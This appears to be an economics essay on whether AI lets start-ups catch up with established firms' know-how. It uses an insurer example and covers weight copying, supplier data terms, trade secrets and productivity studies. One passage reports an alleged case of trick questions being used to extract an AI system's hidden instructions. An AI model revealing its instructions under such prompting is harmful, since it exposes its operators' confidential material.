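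In the model, however, the expert gets the whole gain, because firms compete for her until her wage equals what she adds and they earn no profit. If that happened in claims handling, the established insurer's best handler would become rich and the insurer would be no better off. A real insurer could keep some of the gain if her judgement were worth less elsewhere, for instance because it relied on the fraud investigator and engineer she works with. Know-how that a group holds jointly is therefore more likely to earn money for the firm than what a single expert knows.

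These results apply to AI that can work on its own. If AI can only advise people, Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable gain most, which fits the customer-support study in which novices improved and experts hardly did. An inexperienced start-up would therefore prefer AI that only advises. As AI agents do more work unaided, firms with good experts to supervise them have more to gain, though they may have to pay most of the gain to those experts.

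### Copying the best worker

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a firm staffed by AI could copy its best workers, with all their know-how, as many times as it liked. Human firms can't, because even an outstanding employee can train only a few colleagues at a time.

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, explain that an AI model's knowledge is in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and that a firm can simply copy these weights. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that agents would produce data as they work that can be used to improve them, and that a firm can give every improvement to all its agents at once. If this feedback makes each extra unit of output cheaper, Hadfield and Koh expect industries to concentrate.

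The established insurer could replicate its best office's practice at a new site by copying the AI model's weights. It would no longer need to know why that office works so well before opening another. Rivals would still have to imitate the practice from outside, unless they obtained the weights.

Copying could also give larger firms an advantage in quality. Suppose handlers' skill follows the same bell curve at both firms, so the average handler is equally good at each, but the established insurer has 1,000 handlers and the start-up has 20. The best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average (a standard deviation measures how widely skill varies), while the best of 20 is only about 1.9 above. If each firm replaced all its handlers with copies of its best, the larger firm would gain a clear lead in judgement.

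That lead is fragile, though, because the start-up needs to hire only one outstanding handler to close the gap, rather than the hundreds it would have needed before. The established insurer also has to identify its best handler, and when disputes take years to settle, the person with the best record may just have been lucky. And copies of that handler working alone do not reproduce what she could do with her colleagues.

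Patel also doesn't say where the first excellent AI worker comes from. If every insurer rents the same one, they can all copy it and none gains an advantage. In their paper with Talamàs, Chatterji and Rock suggest that firms might then differ in their internal data and in the kind of model they train. Copying would give a firm an advantage only if its AI had private training, as when an established insurer trains a model on its own disputes. The small firm would also lose one of its main handicaps, because it could handle a sudden rush of claims without finding and training people. Chatterji and colleagues leave open whether start-ups or established firms will do better, and note that anything a founder with many AI employees can build is likely to attract competitors.

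### From control inside a firm to competition between firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model contains one headquarters and its managers, with no rival firms and no customers who could buy elsewhere. It can therefore show when cafés or claims offices are worth more under one owner, but not whether that owner will earn more than its competitors.

Suppose a hundred independent claims offices join ten chains of ten because central ownership has become more efficient. The average firm is now ten times as large, and the industry is more concentrated. But if the chains compete on price, any saving they all make goes to customers, as with the saving on routine work. A chain earns more only if its rivals can't centralise as well as it can. Hadfield and Koh likewise warn that large firms need not have market power.

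A model by researchers at Google DeepMind does include competition. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two abilities of workers, whether human or AI. Competence is skill at the work itself, and coordination is how well workers combine their efforts. In their main example, the most productive firm size is

$$m = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

where *c* measures the workers' average coordination. Competence does not appear in the formula, so if AI only gets better at its tasks, a firm with the same mix of workers produces more but has no reason to grow. Better coordination has a large effect. The best size is 6 workers when *c* is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. If AI's coordination rises above 1, there is no best size, and in a very large market almost all production moves to firms about as large as the market itself.

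Human firms stay well below that threshold, partly because of tacit knowledge. When one person hands work to another, much of what the first person knows gets lost in the summary. Copies of one AI model could pass on everything they are working with, but so far they coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

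Even the giant firm in this model makes no profit, because anyone can rent the same AI and a challenger can offer to replace the whole industry if the giant charges too much. A real giant with private data and loyal customers would be harder to replace, but its profits would come from its data and customers, not from its size alone.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of dealing with outside suppliers as well as the cost of managing staff. It predicts that firms will generally be smaller, but larger where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and routine transaction processing. On that view, a few huge firms might handle claims for cracked windscreens, while small specialists handled difficult injury claims. The established insurer's know-how matters most for injury claims, where this theory gives large firms the least advantage.

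Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is hard to use in defence of established firms, because their large firm depends on AI letting an owner take over know-how from the person who had it. The established insurer's know-how protected it because nobody could do that. Once a regional office's judgement is transferable, its owner can also sell it to a rival. If large firms still win, it is because of λ, the gain from running many offices together, rather than because their knowledge is unwritten.

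The central owner can be a new firm, even one with no knowledge of the business. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence includes "roll-ups", in which a private-equity investor buys many small businesses of the same kind, such as opticians or car washes, and runs them as one. Such add-on purchases rose from 43% of American buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. An investor with enough money and good software could do the same with regional claims offices and become the headquarters in the model, even with no experience of handling claims.

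## How know-how leaks to AI suppliers, rivals and departing staff

The established insurer would gain a lot if all ten of its claims offices worked as well as its best one. To achieve this, it has to put the best office's practice into a form that the other nine can use, and a rival could probably use that form too. Kogut and Zander pointed out in 1992 that when a firm grows by replicating its own technology, it also makes that technology easier to imitate.

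Suppose an insurer has ten offices, and the best one's way of handling disputes saves £1 million a year and would save as much in each of the others. If nobody writes the method down, the insurer gains £10 million over ten years. If head office writes it down and spreads it, the insurer gains £10 million every year until the instructions leak and competition passes the saving on to customers. Writing the method down therefore earns more if the instructions stay secret for more than one year. An insurer with only two offices would have to keep them secret for more than five. A large firm can therefore gain from writing down a method that will leak sooner, even if it is no better at keeping secrets. The example also understates the risk of leaving the method unwritten, because a handler from the best office could join a rival and take the method along.

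Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, studied how quickly firms transferred manufacturing capabilities and how soon competitors imitated their new products. Firms transferred a capability faster when it was easy to codify and teach. Imitation depended on how much of the manufacturing knowledge competitors already shared and how continuously the firm kept improving the product or the process. The study did not find that ease of codification affected how soon competitors imitated. There is thus better evidence that writing know-how down speeds transfer than that it speeds imitation, at least in factories of that period.

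AI may increase the danger because it now takes fewer people to put a copied file to use. Zander and Kogut stressed how hard it is to replicate new knowledge without the community that shares it, but an AI agent could start following a stolen instruction file the same evening. The agent's logs may reveal even more because they can include every correction that experienced handlers made to its drafts. A fine-tuned model, meaning one that a firm has trained further on its own examples, can also be copied. One with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A handler who leaves with that drive can now take some of her colleagues' know-how as well as her own.

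The rival would still lack much of what it needs. The instructions may require the agent to search a claims database that the rival does not have, or to ask an engineer who works for another company.

### What AI suppliers can learn from their customers

At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that the "sovereignty of a firm" would become the year's most discussed topic in AI. He argued that a firm that can't embed its tacit knowledge in the weights of a model it controls has no sovereignty and is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" (Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He thought the location of the data centre mattered least, because encryption largely addresses that concern.

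Nadella (2026) developed the idea that June in an essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*. He distinguished a firm's human capital, such as its people's judgement and relationships, from its "token capital", the AI capability it builds and owns. He advised firms to run private tests of whether a model improves the results they care about, to train models on records of their own work, and to make their institutional memory searchable. As a test of control, he proposed that a firm should be able to replace the general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built on top.

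Know-how stored in a fine-tuned model can easily fail that test, because a model tuned on a supplier's service normally stays there. Instruction files and test cases pass, since the insurer could move them to another supplier's model in an afternoon. But know-how that is easy to move to a new supplier is also easy to take to a rival, so a firm that passes Nadella's test still faces Kogut and Zander's dilemma.

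Microsoft has a commercial interest in this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said he wants to build a platform on which every company can have its own "hill-climbing machine", a system that keeps learning from the firm's work. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* points out that Microsoft's own models lag behind the competition and that it is trying to keep business customers on Azure, its cloud service. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, makes a similar point about Microsoft's position but thinks Nadella is probably right. However, Nadella's test covers only replacing the model, which is convenient for Microsoft because a firm could pass it and still be unable to leave Microsoft.

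The main AI suppliers' business terms mostly rule out training models on what customers type in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar it from training models on what business customers submit or receive, and require it to treat that material as confidential. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and its services agreement commits it not to use their content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Google Cloud's *Data governance and generative AI* contains a similar commitment for its tool for building AI agents. OpenAI and Google also reserve a custom model for the customer it was built for. So if the established insurer's handlers put claim files into a business account, the model that the start-up rents should not get better at settling claims as a result.

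There are exceptions that a careless firm could miss:

- Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe an optional setting that lets the company train on a customer's data.
- Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, anyone who shares a customised version of ChatGPT grants OpenAI an irrevocable licence to copy, modify and distribute its contents, including the instructions. A handler who shared one containing the insurer's settlement rules could not take that licence back.
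- OpenAI's promise about business data covers a list of business, education and developer products. An employee's personal account is not on it.

Anthropic can also change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. If Anthropic broke its promise, the insurer would recover little, because the terms exclude lost profits and cap most claims at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. An insurer with a million policies and a know-how lead worth £10 a year on each could lose £10 million a year. If it spends £300,000 a year on Claude, it could normally claim no more than that, although a court might also order Anthropic to stop the breach.

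Customers can't easily check whether a supplier keeps its word. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but it would also risk losing its business customers if anyone proved this false.

The best-documented dispute over leakage to an AI supplier was about storing customers' data rather than training on it. On 10 June 2026 Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had started keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers whose agreements said it would keep nothing. It wanted to detect misuse that spreads over many sessions and accounts, which it can't do if it discards each conversation immediately. Windows Central's *Anthropic's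 new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, and that Microsoft worried an investigation might expose confidential information to a rival. Microsoft's restriction was a precaution, and neither report describes an actual leak.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement within three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers had complained they could hardly use the best models with sensitive information. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, and its discussions included every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The new system can keep the logs in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own encryption keys. According to Anthropic's *Covered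 Models*, it will arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Large customers evidently have some power over their suppliers. A start-up with thirty employees could not have won this concession alone, though it may benefit from it.

A supplier can also take value from a customer without learning anything. If rebuilding its fine-tuned model elsewhere would cost the insurer £500,000, the supplier can raise its charges by nearly that much in total before the insurer has reason to leave. Nadella's test is a better guide to this risk than to the loss of know-how, and the promises about training do not protect against it.

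### Professionals paid to record their work

AI companies need less data from their customers if they can hire people who have done the job. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models of deals such as share flotations. The same month, TechCrunch reported that Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for AI companies, was paying them a total of more than $1.5 million a day. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argued that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their present and past jobs. The contractors were supposed to remove confidential details first, so confidentiality depended largely on the judgement of people who were being paid to upload the files.

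This trade in expertise certainly exists, but nobody has measured what it costs the professionals' former employers.

An AI company could supply the examples of good decisions by experienced claims handlers that a start-up insurer lacks. Suppose it pays retired handlers $150 an hour to spend three hours on each of 1,000 realistic disputes, deciding what to do and explaining why. The examples would cost $450,000, or $4,500 per insurer if 100 insurers rent the resulting model. Insurers' confidentiality agreements with their AI suppliers would not prevent this, because the examples use none of the insurers' data.

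However, an AI company wants knowledge that it can sell to many customers. A former banker's method of modelling a share flotation is worth recording because banks everywhere use much the same one, whereas few customers would need the names of dishonest repair shops in one region. The trade therefore mainly spreads know-how that many established firms already share. By Barney's test, such know-how was never rare enough to put one established firm ahead of another, but it may have kept newcomers out. Ten established insurers that all settle disputes competently could lose their common advantage over start-ups while keeping whatever distinguishes them from one another. They would also keep know-how that colleagues hold only as a group, since the AI company records people one at a time.

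### Departing staff and the law

Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, followed AI specialists between more than 16,000 American companies, using over 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired AI specialists from firms that had invested in AI. The effect, adjusted for the scale of the workforce, was two to three times as large as for traditional IT. The result held when they used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements to help separate cause from coincidence.

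Hiring from firms with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiment brought significant gains, while hiring from other firms brought little. Wang and colleagues suggest that flat, experimental firms produce generalists who have seen how AI works in practice and can apply it elsewhere. If so, the start-up may leak more know-how through its AI staff than the established insurer does, although it has less to lose.

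The study measures what the new employer gained, which may differ from what the old one lost. AI specialists' skills may also transfer more easily than claims handlers' judgement, much of which is specific to one region and one set of colleagues. Still, the study is evidence that knowledge moves between firms, and no one has shown this happening through AI suppliers' business accounts.

Firms can use non-compete clauses to bar former employees from working for a rival for a set period. California refuses to enforce almost all such clauses. English courts enforce one only if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a court in Texas set it aside before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. An enforceable clause only delays the move to a rival, and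 a twelve-month delay helps a lot if the know-how will be out of date in two years but not much if it will stay useful for twenty.

Trade-secret law instead restricts what a departing employee may take. American federal law and British regulations protect information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Neither stops people from using their general skill in a new job. A handler who moves to the start-up can therefore use her feel for when a claimant will settle, but she may not take the insurer's confidential file on repair shops. A rival may also lawfully work out a secret by studying a product it has bought.

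Writing know-how down thus makes it easier to steal but also easier to defend in court. To win a case, the insurer has to show what the secret was and what it did to protect it. A dated file with restricted access is much better evidence of both than testimony about what everyone in the office knew but never wrote down.

Prompts and model weights can both qualify as trade secrets. Weights qualify more easily if a firm has spent heavily on training and lets outsiders see only the model's answers. A prompt can be harder to protect because it may be short, or its contents may be obvious from how the system behaves. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, whose AI system answers doctors' medical questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used trick questions to make the system reveal its hidden instructions, which OpenEvidence claimed as trade secrets.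 These are only one side's allegations, so they don't establish how well the law protects prompts.

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in 2022, while he still worked there, and the verdict came more than three years later. A delay that long could let a rival use a stolen set of claims instructions for much of their useful life.

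### What each defence costs

The table compares four defences, using the insurer whose best office has a method worth £1 million a year in every office.

| Defence | What it protects against | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running its own model | A supplier seeing or keeping the data | Computers, specialists and perhaps a weaker model | Staff could copy the weights |
| Using several suppliers | One supplier raising prices or cutting off access | Testing and maintaining everything more than once | More companies handle the data |
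| Limiting staff access | One person taking everything | £1 million a year for each office that goes without the method | People with access can still leave |
| Leaving the method unwritten | Anyone copying a file | £9 million a year | The people who know it can still leave |

An insurer that wants its own model could adapt an openly released one to its own claims. It would not have to match the best rented models, which even Microsoft has not managed to do. Nadella suggested at Davos that firms combine several models and build their own by "distilling" them, which means training a new model on the answers of existing ones. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services to train competing AI models. Before paying for a distilled model, the insurer would want legal advice on whether a private model for motor claims competes with Claude.

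Using several suppliers is good protection against losing service. The Stack reports that, days before Nadella's essay appeared, the US government forced Anthropic to cut off global access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A firm with a working alternative could have carried on. But a second supplier slightly increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

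Access limits can hamper work, as when Microsoft's staff had to restrict their use of the most powerful model Anthropic had made widely available. They do little harm if the insurer applies them to local facts. A handler in one region doesn't need the repair-shop lists of the other nine, so she loses nothing if she can't open them, and she can't take them with her if she leaves. Restricting the general method for handling disputes would do more harm, because it earns money only where people can use it.

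Leaving know-how unwritten is by far the most expensive choice in this example, even though it looks free because no bill arrives. It also gives up some legal protection. It makes more sense for knowledge that only a few people need, such as how to deal with one difficult judge.

Kogut and Zander proposed in 1992 that firms deter imitation by continuing to innovate, and their 1995 finding about continuous improvement supports this. If a fifth of the insurer's instructions go out of date each year, about half of a stolen copy will be out of date after three years, while the insurer's own version is still current. Constant updating protects against leaks through every channel, including those the insurer has not thought of. But somebody has to notice that an instruction has stopped working and know what should replace it, so the insurer must keep paying experienced handlers even when AI could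 follow the existing instructions without them.

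## Whether young firms catch up faster than old firms adapt

The start-up insurer has few experienced handlers, partly because it is only two years old. Beraja and Talamàs calculate how much more an economy could produce if AI removed this handicap for every new business. In their thought experiment, new businesses start with the productivity they would otherwise reach only at maturity, and founders can tell in advance which projects would fail early and avoid starting them.

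### What a head start is worth

Beraja and Talamàs call the result the value of organisational learning technologies, or VOLT. It is the economy's output after the change divided by its output before:

$$\text{VOLT} = (y \cdot \ell)^{1-\nu}$$

Here *y* is the size of a typical mature business divided by the size of the average business, and *ℓ* is the same ratio for expected lifespans. As in Atkeson and Kehoe's model, *ν* sets how quickly returns diminish. A "business" means a single workplace, because that is what the data cover.

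In the main case, a business is mature if it opened before 1977. In 2023, American businesses of that age were about three times as large as the average one. Their expected lifespan was 68 years, about seven times the average of 10. With *ν* at a standard value of 0.75, VOLT is (3 × 7)^0.25, or about 2, so output doubles.

Lifespans matter because, in the model, the same number of businesses open each year. If each one lasts seven times as long, seven times as many exist at once. Returns diminish within each business, so the same workers produce more in many small businesses than in a few large ones. But doubling the number of businesses raises output by only 19%.

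| Businesses count as mature after | *y* | *ℓ* | Rise in output | Minimum rise if the number of businesses is fixed | Fall in an old business's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.22 | 1.92 | 24% | 5% | 57% |
| 20 years | 1.59 | 3.82 | 57% | 12% | 84% |
| 46 years | 2.69 | 7.00 | 108% | 28% | 95% |

The paper's introduction gives increases of 22% for the 5-year case and 60% for the 20-year case, but its detailed results give the figures in the table.

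The last column follows from the model's assumption that customers' total spending stays the same. Total profit then stays the same too, and is divided among businesses in proportion to their organisation capital. In the 5-year case, the head start multiplies total organisation capital by 1.22 × 1.92, or 2.34. An old business that has kept all its organisation capital therefore earns 43% of its former profit. Most of the loss comes from having more competitors. If their number stayed fixed, its profit would fall by 18%.

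The economy's gain could therefore be a serious loss for the established insurer, even if its handlers remained as good as ever.

### Why doubling is a potential and not a forecast

Beraja and Talamàs compare two economies in the long run, one where the new technology is in general use and one without it, leaving out the cost of adoption and the years of transition. IESE's *AI's economic impact may lie in codifying organizational knowledge* (2026) describes the timing as uncertain because it depends on how fast companies adopt AI. Beraja and Talamàs's main case also gives new businesses a head start of more than four decades. In the customer-support study, by contrast, AI saved new agents six to eight months.

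The estimate also depends on what limits the number of businesses. If the limit is a fixed supply of good managers, cheaper learning can't produce seven times as many businesses, and output could rise by as little as 28%. Size is also an imperfect measure of know-how, since a new business may be small because banks won't lend to it. If such obstacles make labour effectively 30% more expensive for young businesses than for old ones, VOLT falls from 2.08 to 1.61.

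Part of the doubling comes from selection, the early closure of weak businesses, rather than know-how. Under a mild extra assumption, the model implies that output would rise by at least 63% in the main case if founders could foresee which projects would fail, even if new businesses learned no faster than they do now. It would be wrong to credit know-how with everything above 63%, because a business that learns faster may also be less likely to fail, and the model can't separate the two effects. For the start-up insurer, foresight might mean staying out of a region where fraud would have ruined it, which would save a lot of money but wouldn't teach its handlers when to settle a claim.

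New firms would not get all of the gain, either. If the established insurer opens an eleventh claims office, that office appears in the data as a young business. An old firm that used AI to replicate its best office at new sites would therefore contribute to the same increase in output.

New firms can benefit without access to a rival's secrets. IESE's account mentions other channels, including staff who have worked elsewhere, courses, suppliers and consultants. IESE expects less to change in fields such as outpatient healthcare, where professional training and technical standards already spread much of the knowledge. Across industries, VOLT in the main case ranges from 1.27 to 3.41, with couriers at the top. It has almost no correlation (0.1) with a common measure of how many of an industry's tasks a language model can speed up, so newcomers don't necessarily have the most to learn from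 old firms in industries full of routine paperwork.

New firms show some early signs of doing better. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, compares American industries by how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a business. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose by more than 10% in the industries AI could help most, and those firms were more likely to survive and grew faster. The dissertation attributes the increase to cheaper experiments, so founders may be finding out sooner whether an idea works rather than knowing before they start. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026) similarly found that start-ups whose work was more exposed to generative AI became more productive and grew faster after the release.

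Neither result shows that the new firms have acquired what old firms know. Kim and Kang studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present and rank new products. People working alone drove a sharp rise in launches after ChatGPT appeared, but teams still dominated the top rankings. Teams may also have more money or contacts, so this is only weak evidence that collective know-how still matters.

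### Gains at firms with less organisation capital

If know-how complements AI, as step 4 of the argument holds, firms with a lot of know-how should gain the most from investing in AI. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) provides some evidence on this, measuring AI investment by firms' employment of people with AI skills, from machine learning to AI agents. The data cover American public companies over 15 years (Babina, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*).

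A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with about one percentage point of additional productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports six-year totals of 6.2 percentage points for sales per worker and 7.5 for total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs combined. Babina and colleagues found no such link over the previous decade. The gains built up over several years, so they may have been too small to detect earlier.

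One percentage point a year is valuable, but it is a slow way for a firm to catch up. A firm 20% less productive than its rival would need about 22 years to draw level, even if the rival's growth did not speed up.

Babina and colleagues used job descriptions to judge which jobs build organisation capital, for example by codifying a firm's private knowledge or redesigning its processes. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs built organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that built it, and were especially strong at firms that had started with less of it.

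This last result counts against the established insurer. It suggests that AI has so far done more to supply some of what less experienced firms lacked than to multiply what experienced firms already had. But a public company with little organisation capital is not a start-up with thirty employees, and may be old and badly run. It may also have lacked good records rather than know-how. And a firm can gain more than its rival and still be well behind it.

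The link between AI and productivity growth could also arise because good managers invest in AI and improve other parts of the firm. According to Long, earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring and industry shocks do not explain the result, but this does not rule out good management.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not uniformly have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. This is less encouraging than Babina and colleagues' finding but compatible with it, because a company can improve quickly from a low level. Outside the technology sector, firms whose employees are already less productive may also find AI more attractive.

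### Knowledge that fits an old design

An old firm may gain less from AI because some of its know-how fits a way of working that AI makes obsolete. In 1990 the management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained how a similar problem arises in manufacturing. They distinguished knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts fit together. Once a design is stable, a firm builds this second kind of knowledge into its organisation. Each team looks after one part, engineers learn which colleagues to talk to, and they stop paying attention to questions already settled in the design.

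Engineers' familiarity with their firm's product saves time, but it can mislead them when a competitor rearranges the parts. Henderson and Clark studied makers of the machines that align patterns on silicon wafers during chip production. Kasper Instruments was a leader in one generation of these machines. When Canon introduced a machine with similar parts but different relationships among them, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Their knowledge of the parts made it harder to see that the relationships among them had changed.

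At the established insurer, a suspicious claim goes from the handler to the engineer and then to the lawyer. If AI could examine the photographs, search earlier claims and check the policy within a minute of a claim arriving, it might make sense for one person to decide most claims immediately and for the engineer to check only a sample. The engineer's ability to spot a false repair estimate would be as useful as before, but the staff's knowledge of whom to ring, and in what order, would lose much of its value and might even hinder them.

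The start-up has no such habits to unlearn, but it has fewer people who can spot a false estimate, so it won't necessarily win. Henderson and Clark's argument implies that an old firm's lead is safest when AI speeds up the existing steps and most at risk when it changes their order.

### What happened in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested whether older manufacturers lose more when they adopt AI. They expected this because experience with an old technology may not carry over to a new one. Their surveys covered the use of industrial AI in 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread. This included cameras that inspect products, automated vehicles and software that predicts when a machine will fail, so an insurer's experience with language models could be quite different.

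McElheran and colleagues compared how about 55,000 firms performed in 2012 and 2017, assuming that practically no manufacturer used AI in 2012. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2% on average. They then followed the firms that survived until 2021. Their estimates imply the following effects of the same increase in AI use at different firm ages.

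| Firm's age | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Additional growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 40 years | −3.4% | +0.1% |

The initial effect turns negative at a firm age of about 13 years. Suppose a five-year-old manufacturer was 20% less productive than a 40-year-old rival, and both started using this much AI. The gap would shrink to about 15% in the first period and 14% by the end of the second. Most of it would still be there nine years after the starting point.

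The first comparison covers only firms that already existed in 2012, so it provides little evidence about real start-ups. The later growth figures leave out firms that closed, so they are probably too favourable. McElheran and colleagues are less confident in the later gains than in the early losses, because firms that were going to grow anyway may have been more likely to use AI.

Economists call an initial loss followed by growth a J-curve. In the factory data, plants that used more AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff during the initial loss. Firms that wanted to grow by entering new markets lost less than others, perhaps because they could spread the cost of the new system over more sales. Firms that emphasised low costs did not have smaller losses.

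From 2017 to 2021, surviving firms' additional growth in sales per worker averaged 0.3%, far too little to make up for the earlier 2% loss. The upward part of the J-curve may come later.

### Why the 44% loss applies to few plants

The same study contains a far larger estimate, a 44% loss in total factor productivity for each standard deviation increase in AI use. Because plants that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect productivity, McElheran and colleagues looked for something that led some plants to use more AI but did not otherwise affect their productivity. They chose managers' answers to a question about barriers to AI.

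Plants whose managers did not report a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI (0.083 standard deviations) and produced about 6% less per worker than otherwise similar plants. If the extra AI caused that entire difference, an increase of a full standard deviation, about twelve times as large, would reduce output per worker by 54%, because percentage losses compound. The same method gives the 44% loss in total factor productivity.

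Expertise changes the decision to use a lot of AI at only a few plants. Suppose that out of 100 plants, 20 would use a lot of AI with or without expertise, 77 would not in either case, and 3 would do so only if they had expertise. The estimate comes from comparing plants with and without expertise, so it measures AI's effect only at those 3, because the other 97 would have made the same choice either way. In the actual sample, plants whose choice depended on expertise made up about 3% of the total.

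These plants were also poorly prepared. McElheran and colleagues found that they were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised and 48% less likely to share a site with headquarters. They probably had less data to train AI on and less help from senior managers. A plant that had prepared for AI for years would have no reason to expect a 44% loss.

If managers who report no shortage of AI expertise run slightly less productive plants for a reason other than AI use, the calculation also multiplies that difference by twelve. It is reassuring that among plants that make small custom orders, where expertise did not lead to more AI use, plants with expertise were not significantly less productive. Still, the losses of 1% to 2% in the study's simpler comparisons are a better guide to the typical manufacturer.

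### What old plants gave up

McElheran and colleagues applied the same method to plants of different ages and found the loss almost entirely at those more than 25 years old, where they estimated it at 68%. Younger plants showed no significant change. The 68% estimate warrants the same caution as the 44%, but the simpler comparison of firms in the table also shows larger losses with age.

Old plants that adopted more AI also dropped management practices that had worked well. Their front-line workers took less part in reviewing performance figures and knew less about production targets. Such practices help the whole plant use what individual workers know. McElheran and colleagues cite an earlier study of a car factory where workers noted problems on whiteboards, and managers could then change the process for everyone who did the same job.

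Using other estimates of how much these practices raise productivity, McElheran and colleagues calculate that old plants lost 29% to 32% of their productivity by giving them up. They describe this as roughly half of the 68% loss, which overstates the practices' share because losses compound. A plant that loses 32% of its productivity keeps 68%, and other causes would have to remove 53% of that to bring the total loss to 68%, so those causes reduced productivity more than dropping the practices did.

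McElheran and colleagues suggest that lost experience could account for the rest. This is plausible, but nobody measured the experience, so the effect of know-how is again inferred from what is left unexplained.

The finding about dropped practices is more useful because managers can act on it. The established insurer might install an AI system that ranks difficult claims, then cancel the weekly meeting where handlers discussed them because it seems redundant. But the engineer also learned at that meeting which handlers' hunches to trust. If the insurer keeps the meeting, it may avoid part of the loss that old factories suffered. Some of the disadvantage of age would then come from a mistake that well-managed firms could avoid.

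A firm with many sites can also reduce the loss in another way. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants gained about 40% in output per worker when other plants in the same firm used more AI. This estimate relies on the same question about expertise, so its size is doubtful too. But the idea makes sense, because one plant can go through the disruption of working out how to use AI and the others can copy what worked. The established insurer could try a new claims process in one of its ten offices and still have nine working normally if the trial went badly, whereas the start-up would be experimenting on its whole business. This advantage comes from having several sites, so a large firm would have it even if it were only a few years old.

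### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

Young firms don't automatically know how to organise their work around AI either. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a 2025 experiment in which the management researchers Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested whether 515 start-ups were held back by not knowing where AI would be useful in their work.

All the start-ups received technical training and access to leading AI models through an online programme run by the business school INSEAD. Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* puts the value of the free AI credits and software at about $25,000 per firm. Of the start-ups, 255 were randomly assigned to weekly workshops on how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The other 260 attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

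In one of the case studies, a company used AI to take over all eight steps of collecting customers' unpaid bills. A founder who saw only the tool might have used it just to draft reminder letters.

The start-ups that studied such cases found 44% more uses for AI, especially in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, while their demand for labour did not change.

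Start-ups were assigned at random, so the comparison is good evidence that the workshops helped. The revenue figure needs more caution, because a few successes can double a small average. Buteau reports that only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the beginning, and the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes one start-up that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. If 100 ordinary participants averaged $5,000, adding eleven firms like that one would nearly double the group's total revenue.

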